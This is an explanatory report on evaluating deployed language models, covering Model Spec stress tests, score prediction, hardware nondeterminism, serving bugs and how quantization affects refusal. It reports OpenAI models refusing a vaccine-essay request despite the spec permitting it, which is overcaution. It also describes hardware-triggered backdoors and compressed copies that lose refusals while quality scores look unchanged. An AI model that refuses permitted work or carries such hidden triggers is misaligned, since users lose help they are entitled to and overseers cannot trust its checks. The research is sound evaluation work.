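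Models can disagree without any specification being at fault, especially when they come from different companies. To connect disagreement to faults in a specification, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's Model Spec, which they described as the only detailed specification then public. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and judged whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with it. The researchers were most interested in cases where a majority of judges found a problem with all five replies, because if the specification is clear, at least one of five very different replies ought to pass.

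All five replies failed in 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When the researchers sorted scenarios by the amount of disagreement, the share rose from 0.7 per cent at the low end to 9.7 per cent at the high end. They read examples and found real conflicts in the specification. One common conflict was between the principle "assume best intentions" and the restrictions on dangerous information. A request for risky information that also has legitimate research uses can lead a model to violate one or the other.

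Disagreement between models is therefore useful for deciding where to look for faults in a specification, but it is weak evidence of a fault in any particular case. Even when disagreement was high, at least one reply passed in about 90 per cent of scenarios. Sensitive requests might also cause both the disagreement and the failures, because models differ over them and judges are quick to object to them. The evidence of faults in the text itself comes mainly from examples that the researchers read, some of which have another possible explanation. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a tension between principles, but the models may equally have failed to follow a clear rule.

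The method needs no new system, but it relies on existing models to interpret the text, and these models often disagreed. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of replies, and Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48 per cent of replies and o3 with 36 per cent. The result depends heavily on how strict the standard is. When one judge's objection was enough to fail a reply, all five replies failed in 49.4 per cent of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7 per cent.

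Some of this disagreement is useful for revising the document. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. o3 accepted the reply because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two established theories was inaccurate. A revision of the Model Spec could settle this by stating whether an omission can violate factual accuracy. The researchers checked the judges' disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations, not mistakes. Even so, a model's difficulty with a passage doesn't prove that people would find it unclear.

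The stress test also found gaps that counting violations would miss. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some offered other safety advice and others only refused, yet the judges rated all the replies as compliant. The test is weakest for the most dangerous requests, because the models that wrote the scenarios often refused to write ones containing such requests.

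### Predicting scores from a description

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked whether a language model can predict a test score from a description of the test. They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 1,519 papers. For each result, one model described the task, how the data was collected, the scoring method and the prompting method, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. A second model then predicted the score from this description, on a scale from 0 to 100.

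The best predictor, GPT-5, was wrong by 14.8 points on average for results from 2025. Guessing the average score every time gave an error of 23.0 points. The descriptions therefore contain useful information, but when the predicted score is 80, the actual score could easily be 65 or 95. In a small trial, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. On 63 safety results, GPT-5's error was 15.8 points. The hospital's safety officer, who will accept a difference of two points, couldn't use such a prediction in place of a test.

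GPT-5 might have seen the published results in training, so Park and colleagues collected 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. GPT-5's error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 when it could search the web, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. Memory of the exact results is therefore unlikely to explain most of its success. However, the descriptions had an advantage over a real plan because they came from finished papers, in which the details were already settled.

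Many of the largest errors arose because GPT-5 stayed too close to the score that random guessing would produce, or underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps of reasoning. The second problem matters for the hospital's agent, which has to search, read and draft to finish a task. The forecasts were better at ranking versions of the same test by difficulty, so Park and colleagues recommend them for deciding which tests to run first.

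### Matching tasks to abilities

A description of the test doesn't include anything specific to the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks and models on the same scales. It uses 18 rubrics to rate what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved. It might score 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth score measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

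GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. The researchers then ran 15 models on all the questions. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other, plotted the success rate at each level, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for natural science and answered 62 per cent of those questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

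Someone can then rate a new task and compare its demands with the model's abilities. If the model's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and the task's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0), the model will probably fail because the task demands a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. To get more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier for each model. It takes a question's 19 numbers and gives a probability of success. They compared it with a classifier that uses a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model fine-tuned to make the same predictions.

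The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Random predictions score 0.5, as does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What was new to the predictor | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Summary of words |
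|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings help most on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is also the hospital's situation. Even there, their advantage over the fine-tuned Llama nearly disappears for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, with scores of 0.71 and 0.70. The researchers suggest that the questions were too easy to show where such models fail. Calibration improved more consistently. On new benchmarks, predicted probabilities differed from observed success rates by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

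*Nature* has since published the work. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports prediction accuracy of about 88 per cent on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The 2025 preprint also reports 0.88 for GPT-4o, but that figure is an AUROC, which does not measure the share of predictions that were right. The AUROC was 0.88 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.83 for entirely new benchmarks.

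Later researchers have applied similar ideas to agents and to jobs. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predict whether a coding agent will complete a task that no agent has tried, using features of the task such as the problem statement and the state of the code. They represent the agent as a model combined with a scaffold, which lets them estimate a new agent's ability and makes the scaffold part of what they measure. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses 19,535 questions to compare models with the demands of work. None of the questions reaches level 5 on any scale, and few reach level 4, so predictions for very demanding work have to extrapolate.

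All these methods need results from a model that someone has already run. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) relies on such results even more directly, because it predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. An ability profile also describes only the configuration that the evaluators tested. If compression makes the hospital's copy less capable, the original profile will overstate that copy's abilities.

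An ability profile covers only capabilities, so it doesn't cover propensities such as the refusal rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for propensities, but their published predictions don't cover refusal. To forecast how often a model will misbehave in use, developers start from records of real conversations instead.

### Can the text alone establish conformity?

It seems that people can show a specification to be inconsistent or incomplete without a system, but they need the system to show that it conforms. The stress test supports the second claim. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI trained all five of its models to follow the same Model Spec, yet they disagreed strongly in 26,295 scenarios after the researchers removed near-duplicates. In almost a quarter of randomly chosen scenarios, at least one of the five failed the compliance check. Some of these failures may have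 occurred because the judges used a version of the document from April 2025, while GPT-4o first appeared in 2024. Still, a reader with only the document could not have known which models would follow it in which cases.

The conclusion needs two qualifications. A contradiction in the text shows that no system can conform in that case. People can also sometimes prove conformity from an exact design, as with the program that rejects any drug order without a pharmacist's approval, provided the built system stays within that design.

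Some researchers want to make such proofs the normal standard for powerful systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with this aim. It argues that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards, so the standards for AI should be at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence. The paper argues that research could plausibly make this feasible and keep such systems competitive with others. If that research succeeds, a specification would be precise enough for a developer to prove that a system meets it.

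The main objection is that harm is hard to specify. The hospital can state precisely that no order above a certain dose may reach the pharmacy without approval, because both the dose and the approval are entries in a database. "The agent never harms a patient" is much harder to state precisely, because false reassurance, a delay, or a correct answer to someone who intends to misuse it can all harm a patient. To prove that the agent never does harm, the engineers would have to define harm using only what their mathematical description of the hospital includes. If the definition leaves out false reassurance, the agent can still persuade a sick person to stay at home even when the proof is valid.

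Guarantees therefore look most achievable where harm is a recognisable event, such as an unapproved order, and least achievable for rules like "refuse dangerous requests". A formal version of the Model Spec would have to settle every dispute between the three judges in the stress test. Writing one would help even before any system existed, because a program can search simple formal rules exhaustively for contradictions. But the program couldn't check whether the formal rules still meant what their authors intended, so people would have to go back to hard cases, such as the visitor and her father, and decide whether the reply the rules require is the one they want.

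## Does the same model give the same answers on different hardware?

Two machines with the same weights often produce different replies, even if a specification settles exactly how the model should reply. If the hospital's engineers loaded the laboratory's original file onto their own chips without compressing it, and always took the most probable token, many replies would still differ from the laboratory's.

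"The same answers" can mean the same text, the same probability for every possible text, or the same average score on a test. Rounding slightly changes the probabilities and often changes the text. In the experiments so far, it hasn't reliably raised or lowered average scores. Faults in the serving software can do much more damage, and developers have missed several in testing.

### From a rounding error to a different word

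*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how chips differ. The researchers used a matrix multiplication to square every number in a 100 by 100 grid and add up the squares. Each number was 0.01, so the exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 chip gave 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 gave 0.99999905. The software had selected a different routine to suit each chip, and the routines grouped the additions differently.

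The number of chips can also change the grouping, because each chip computes part of a sum and the system then combines the parts. Thinking Machines found that batch size changes the grouping too.

How much the order matters depends on the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps 8 significant binary digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps 11, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If a machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1, each small number is too small to change the total, which stays at 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

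A language model's final step computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. When two tokens are almost tied, a small change in their scores can change which one scores higher.

Yuan and colleagues describe two runs that produced the same text up to a certain point. In one run, the next word had a 49.75 per cent probability of being "know" and a 43.91 per cent probability of being "have". In the other, "have" was at 46.65 per cent and "know" at 46.64 per cent. The texts therefore diverged from that word on.

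The probabilities in the first of these runs imply that the two scores were 0.125 apart, which is also the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, moving one of them by a single step could have tied them.

### When rounding cannot change the choice

Suppose no token's score differs by more than *d* between two machines. Under greedy decoding, both machines will choose the same token if the top two scores on one machine differ by more than 2*d*, because the leading token can lose at most *d* and any rival can gain at most *d* on the other.

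For example, if scores move by at most 0.05, a lead of 0.3 is safe. A lead of 0.08 could disappear, but it would survive if both scores moved in the same direction. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, show that the choice changes if and only if some rival gains more on the leader than it was behind. They call the 2*d* rule safe but loose, because *d* has to cover the largest shift in the whole vocabulary, and the token with that shift is rarely one of the top two.

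Du and colleagues tested this by running the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same chip. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, gave different texts for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of those, the top two scores were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the texts separated. Where the texts agreed, the median gap between the top two scores at a comparable point was about 5.9. The rounding error built up in the model's layers was about the same in both groups, so the gap was a much better predictor of whether the text would change. In the other 29 problems where the texts differed, the gap was above the researchers' near-tie threshold of 0.001, and they attribute the change to errors from earlier in the calculation.

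Even if a flip is very unlikely at any one token, it becomes likely over a long reply. If the chance is *p* per token and the tokens are independent, two replies of *n* tokens will differ somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, this is about 5 per cent over 500 tokens and 63 per cent over 10,000. Yuan and colleagues let their reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, produce up to 32,768 tokens. At that length the probability would be 96 per cent.

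The risk in BF16 seems to be much higher than 1 in 10,000. When Yuan and colleagues ran one reasoning model in 12 configurations on a set of competition problems, the first difference appeared after an average of 46 tokens in BF16 and 430 in FP16.

### Accuracy in twelve configurations

Those 12 configurations covered every combination of two chip types (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at BF16, FP16 and FP32 precision. Every run used greedy decoding, so with exact arithmetic each model would have given identical replies in every configuration.

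The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
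| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

On a test of 30 problems, a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points amounts to fewer than three problems. The share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of about 9.1 points, so the spread is roughly what one would see if the model had an even chance of solving each problem and each configuration were an independent attempt. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

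The spread is still a problem for anyone who compares models on a short test with one run each. A laboratory might report that its new model beats the old one by five points on AIME'24, when a different batch size could have reversed the order. Reply length also varied. For the model with the 9.15 figure, the number of tokens per reply had a standard deviation of about 9,200 in BF16, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yuan and colleagues point out that this affects research on shortening reasoning, which has to report reply length.

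The reasoning models varied more partly because they produced longer outputs, which gave them more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely next tokens in these models often have very similar probabilities. They did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters or a wide range of chips, and they acknowledge that these might behave differently.

### Text, probabilities and averages

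The strictest standard is identical text, which models running in BF16 usually do not produce. For the two reasoning models, at least 99.6 per cent of the questions in every test produced more than one text across the 12 configurations. For the ordinary models, the share was between 53 and 100 per cent. FP32 reduced it to between 0 and 30 per cent, depending on the model and test, so even FP32 does not guarantee identical text.

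Du and colleagues got similar results when they compared BF16 with FP16, with different texts for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts across six models. But when they repeated a request in the same format on the same chip, every bit matched. An auditor therefore has a good chance of reproducing a logged reply word for word with the original configuration and the same batch, but a poor chance if the configuration differs.

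If a system samples its tokens at random, its text changes from run to run anyway, so it is fairer to compare the token probabilities. These aren't exactly the same across configurations either. Before the texts diverged, the probability of the most likely token typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points in BF16 and below 0.1 in FP16.

The effect of such small shifts on the probabilities of whole replies is hard to determine. If two machines' probabilities for any set of next tokens differ by at most *e* at each step, their probabilities for any set of *n*-token replies differ by at most *n* × *e*. With *e* at 0.3 percentage points, this limit exceeds 100 per cent at 334 tokens, so it rules nothing out for replies of that length or longer. The real difference is probably far smaller, since rounding errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Neither Yuan and colleagues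 nor Du and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole replies directly.

The evidence mostly suggests that a model's average score stays the same even when most of its replies change. Yuan and colleagues found that using more chips and smaller batches tended to make token probabilities less stable, although the effect of adding chips was inconsistent on the A100. They found no clear pattern in how the number of chips or the batch size affected accuracy.

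Yuan and colleagues also repeated AIME'24 with random sampling in six configurations. With 16 attempts per problem in BF16, the standard deviation of average accuracy across configurations ranged from 0.6 to 1.7 points, depending on the model. With 64 attempts, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. More attempts would not remove a real difference between configurations, but four times as many should halve random noise. On average, the spread fell by slightly more than half. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the spread at 64 attempts was even larger in FP32 than in BF16, which they attribute to the small number of problems. Most of the remaining spread seems to come from random sampling.

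A model's average score can stay stable while many of its individual answers change. In Du and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 school mathematics problems, the model solved 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16. But it solved 9 problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so 19 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which got 66 per cent of the problems right, changed on only 2 per cent. Different text can also produce the same outcome. On a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the same text in both formats for 26 per cent of problems, but the pass or fail result was the same for 98 per cent.

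The one-point difference between 27 and 28 doesn't prove that the two formats are equally accurate. With 19 changed answers in 100, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 8.5 points, so the test could have missed a real difference of several points. The hospital's safety officer, who can accept a change of up to two points, would need a much larger test.

The officer also wants to know about refusals, but these experiments measured mathematics and programming. The margin rule gives some reason for optimism, because if the first token of a refusal is well ahead of the alternatives, rounding won't change the refusal, and only borderline requests are at risk. However, the hospital's chips come from a different maker than the laboratory's. Möller and colleagues note that changing manufacturers also changes the numerical software, adding another source of deviation. They used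 only Nvidia chips, as did Yuan and colleagues.

This optimism also assumes that nobody has tampered with the weights. Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker can manipulate an image classifier so that it gives a chosen image different labels on different chips.

### The cost of repeatable replies

The most obvious way to make replies more repeatable is to use FP32 throughout, but according to Yuan and colleagues, this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It needs 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of replies diverged in their test. Because the arithmetic is still 32-bit, LayerCast mainly saves memory rather than time.

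Du and colleagues' method recalculates the final scores in FP32 only when the top two are less than 0.001 apart, which happens at about 1 per cent of tokens. For TinyLlama on the mathematics problems, this raised the share of texts that were identical in BF16 and FP16 from 41 to 63 per cent and added less than 4 per cent to the running time. Doing all the calculations in FP32, with the weights still stored in the two 16-bit formats, gave 88 per cent agreement but took 38 per cent longer.

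Recalculating the final scores at every token gave 60 per cent agreement, surprisingly less than when they were recalculated only for near-ties. Du and colleagues explain that it changed scores where the two formats had already agreed, which created new differences. Recalculating only for near-ties stopped helping once a batch contained eight or more requests, so it is a poor fit for a busy service.

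Batch-invariant routines split each sum in the same way whatever the batch size, so other people's traffic no longer affects a reply. When Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to an ordinary set-up, it got 80 different replies; with batch-invariant routines, it got only one. Thinking Machines also found the new routines noticeably slower, taking 42 seconds for a task that took 26 seconds with the usual ones. The SGLang engine has since adopted the approach, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Batch invariance does not by itself make two types of chip give the same answers, because each may still need a different routine.

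Repeatability helps the hospital investigate an incident, because the engineers can replay the conversation and see what the model did. It doesn't make the replies any better. To measure accuracy, Yuan and colleagues recommend running the model many times with random sampling and reporting the average accuracy and reply length with error bars. They advise evaluators who can do only one greedy run to use FP32.

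### Faults in the serving software

Rounding changes scores slightly, but a bug can make the system compute something else. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that replies had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, and the bugs affected these platforms differently.

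One bug sent ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. It affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic, this rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Later messages from the same person tended to go to the same server, so some users had many bad replies while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, the bug never affected more than 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

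Another bug, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in a reply to an English question. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic this bug affected.

The remaining bug came from rounding. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities in 16 bits, but the TPU compiler ran some steps in 32 bits. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and the token then dropped out of the list of candidates. Engineers found a workaround in December 2024.

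In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. With a fault like this, the software may discard the most probable token before choosing, even if that token has a large lead. Anthropic confirmed the problem in one model, Haiku 3.5, suspected it in two others, and switched to an exact method.

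Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried the changes on small groups of users. It admits that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy tests. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

Average scores are a poor way to detect a bug that affects few requests. A bug that affects 0.8 per cent of requests can lower an average score by at most 0.8 points, even if every affected reply fails. The laboratory's refusal test, with 1,000 requests and a rate of 98 per cent, has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so repeating it during the early weeks of the routing bug could easily have shown nothing unusual. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and decided to run quality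 tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent. Tibo's report with the Codex team, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), describes how they ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found "slight performance issues" on some older machines, and removed those machines from service. This is direct evidence that average quality can differ between types of hardware in a live service, but the report doesn't state how large the difference was or whether rounding or a fault caused it.

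The Codex team also found a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The bug could make the model switch to another language in the middle of an answer, and it affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product statistics had immediately shown a problem. During the investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same set-up as its customers.

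Quality can also fall when the chips and the inference engine are working correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, attributes such a decline to three changes to the product around the model. One, in March, reduced the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. Tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users complained and the company reversed the change. Another, in April, added an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but when engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a drop of 3 per cent.

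The third fault was a bug in how Claude Code stored conversations. If a user returned after more than an hour, the program was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the model no longer had its reasons for earlier choices. Anthropic doesn't report what share of users this affected. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in conversations left idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most of the sessions that staff used for testing.

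## Does compressing a model change how safely it behaves?

Compression can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, and a compressed copy that still writes well may have lost most of its refusals. The size and direction of the change vary from one compressed copy to the next. Compression is a bigger change than switching chips, because it alters the numbers that enter the calculation. Different chips round the same calculation differently, which alters many replies but hasn't reliably moved average scores.

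The hospital's engineers would probably check that their compressed copy still answers questions correctly and in good English. The main question in most of the recent studies is whether that check also gives any information about refusals.

### Three places to compress

Weight quantization shrinks the file of weights before anyone runs the model. Developers usually publish weights with 16 bits each, and engineers reduce this to 8, 4 or fewer. GGUF, the file format of the llama.cpp inference engine, has levels such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, where the digit after the Q gives the approximate number of bits. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* puts Q5_K_M at about 5.5 bits per weight, Q4_K_M at 4.85 and Q3_K_S at 3.5. AWQ and GPTQ, two other methods, both use about 4 bits. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that most affect its intermediate values, and protects those.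 GPTQ works through the model one layer at a time and picks rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original.

The key-value cache stores intermediate results. For every token so far, each layer keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. With long texts, the cache can take up most of the memory. A host can store the cache with fewer bits without changing the model's weights.

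Context compression shortens the input. A second network, the encoder, turns a long text into a short series of vectors, which the model receives instead of the original tokens.

### Rounding four weights to 4 bits

Four bits can label 16 levels. Suppose a group of weights contains −0.30, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.45. A simple method spaces the levels evenly from the smallest weight to the largest, so the step is (0.45 + 0.30) / 15 = 0.05. Rounding to the nearest level leaves the smallest and largest weights unchanged, but 0.07 becomes 0.05 and 0.12 becomes 0.10. The file stores the level numbers 0, 7, 8 and 15, along with the lowest level and the step. Real groups are larger. If 64 weights share a lowest level and a step, each stored in 16 bits, each weight takes an average of 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits.

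The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. If all four inputs are 1, rounding lowers the total from 0.34 to 0.30. If the third input is −1 instead, the two errors cancel and the total stays at 0.10. The same rounding can therefore change the model's response to one request but not to another.

Outliers make rounding worse for unrelated weights. If the largest weight were 2.70, the step would be 0.20, and both 0.07 and 0.12 would become 0.10, so the copy would lose the difference between them.

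### Copies that write well but refuse less

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether a quality check can justify skipping a safety test. The study covers 51 pairs of model and format. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), from the same project, the six models have between 1.2 and 7.6 billion parameters, and 40 of the pairs use GGUF while 11 use AWQ or GPTQ.

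Three scores measured quality. BERTScore compares a reply's meaning with a reference text's, ROUGE-L measures how much their word sequences overlap, and a third score measures coherence. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, social bias, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's refusals. The language model Gemma 3 12B judged the replies.

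Kadadekar classed a row as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine rows met both conditions, with refusal down by 12 to 68 points. A tenth, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, narrowly missed because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
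| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

An engineer looking only at BERTScore would have preferred the compressed Llama 3.2 1B to the original. The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ rows. Two of the other four, both from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so a quality check would have caught them.

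Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between each quality measure and each safety measure within each model. For all 36 pairs, the correlation was positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. Each correlation uses only a few formats, so chance may explain some of the differences, and the nine rows are better evidence.

The milder formats did much better. At both Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M, the refusal rate measured by the judge changed by at most 2.73 points in any of the six models, although Kadadekar rejected one of the Q4_K_M copies after further safety checks. Still, the hospital's safety officer, who allows a change of two points, couldn't accept even Q5_K_M on this evidence. Kadadekar did not run formal tests of equivalence.

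The results also depend on how refusals are counted. The table shows losses in what the study calls direct refusal, while the Q5_K_M figure comes from the judge's labels. For one copy of Mistral 7B, the judge and a method that searches for typical refusal phrases differed by 65 points. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S copy changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Q3_K_S row would not have reached the ten-point threshold. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses appear with either method, as the judge also found falls of more than 50 points. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items, it agreed with the first judge on 89.9 per cent, and none of the dangerous rows changed category.

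The study has one author, used no human labels, and tested only single requests in English. Kadadekar warns against applying its results to models of 13 billion parameters or more.

### Medical models and milder results

Weight quantization also reduced refusals in a test similar to the hospital's case. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, compressed five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GPTQ and sent them 450 harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 37.3 to 30.7 per cent, or about 30 fewer refusals. This 4-bit model lost at most 1.7 per cent of its accuracy on multiple-choice medical tests. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9 per cent of its accuracy on those tests.

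The choice of model mattered far more than the number of bits. Refusal rates before compression ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 per cent, and the two lowest were from medical models without instruction tuning (training to respond to requests). Qwen2.5-7B's score on emergency conversations dropped by 27 per cent at 4 bits, but this was based on only 19 conversations, and the model graded its own replies.

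Some compressed copies hardly changed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9 per cent of a set of harmful English prompts at full precision, 93.7 per cent with AWQ, 93.4 per cent with GPTQ, and 92.4 and 93.1 per cent with two 8-bit formats. These differences are within the variation between runs. With SmoothQuant, 99.8 per cent of Gemma-7B's output was invalid, so the model gave no unsafe answers but no safe ones either.

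Compression can also affect some aspects of a model's safety more than others. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found in *Jagged Robustness* that quantization could weaken Qwen3-4B's safeguards and worsen its bias while its truthfulness stayed more stable.

Little evidence exists on how weight quantization affects refusal in large models. Twagirayezu and Mitra cite work by Zhan and colleagues (2025) in which quantized models of 65 to 72 billion parameters kept their performance on biomedical language tasks, but those tasks didn't measure refusal.

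### Rounding error compared with random noise

The results may conflict because refusal is fragile, so that any disturbance of the weights would shift it. The direction of the shift would depend on the model, so studies of different models would disagree. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this idea on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

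Kaya first measured how much changes when compression should have no important effect, using 8-bit copies whose predictions on ordinary text were almost identical to the originals'. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the copies' replies still differed in wording, and the judge's verdict changed for 3 to 10 per cent of requests. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, and no copy's overall rate shifted significantly. A changed verdict on one request is therefore not evidence of harm.

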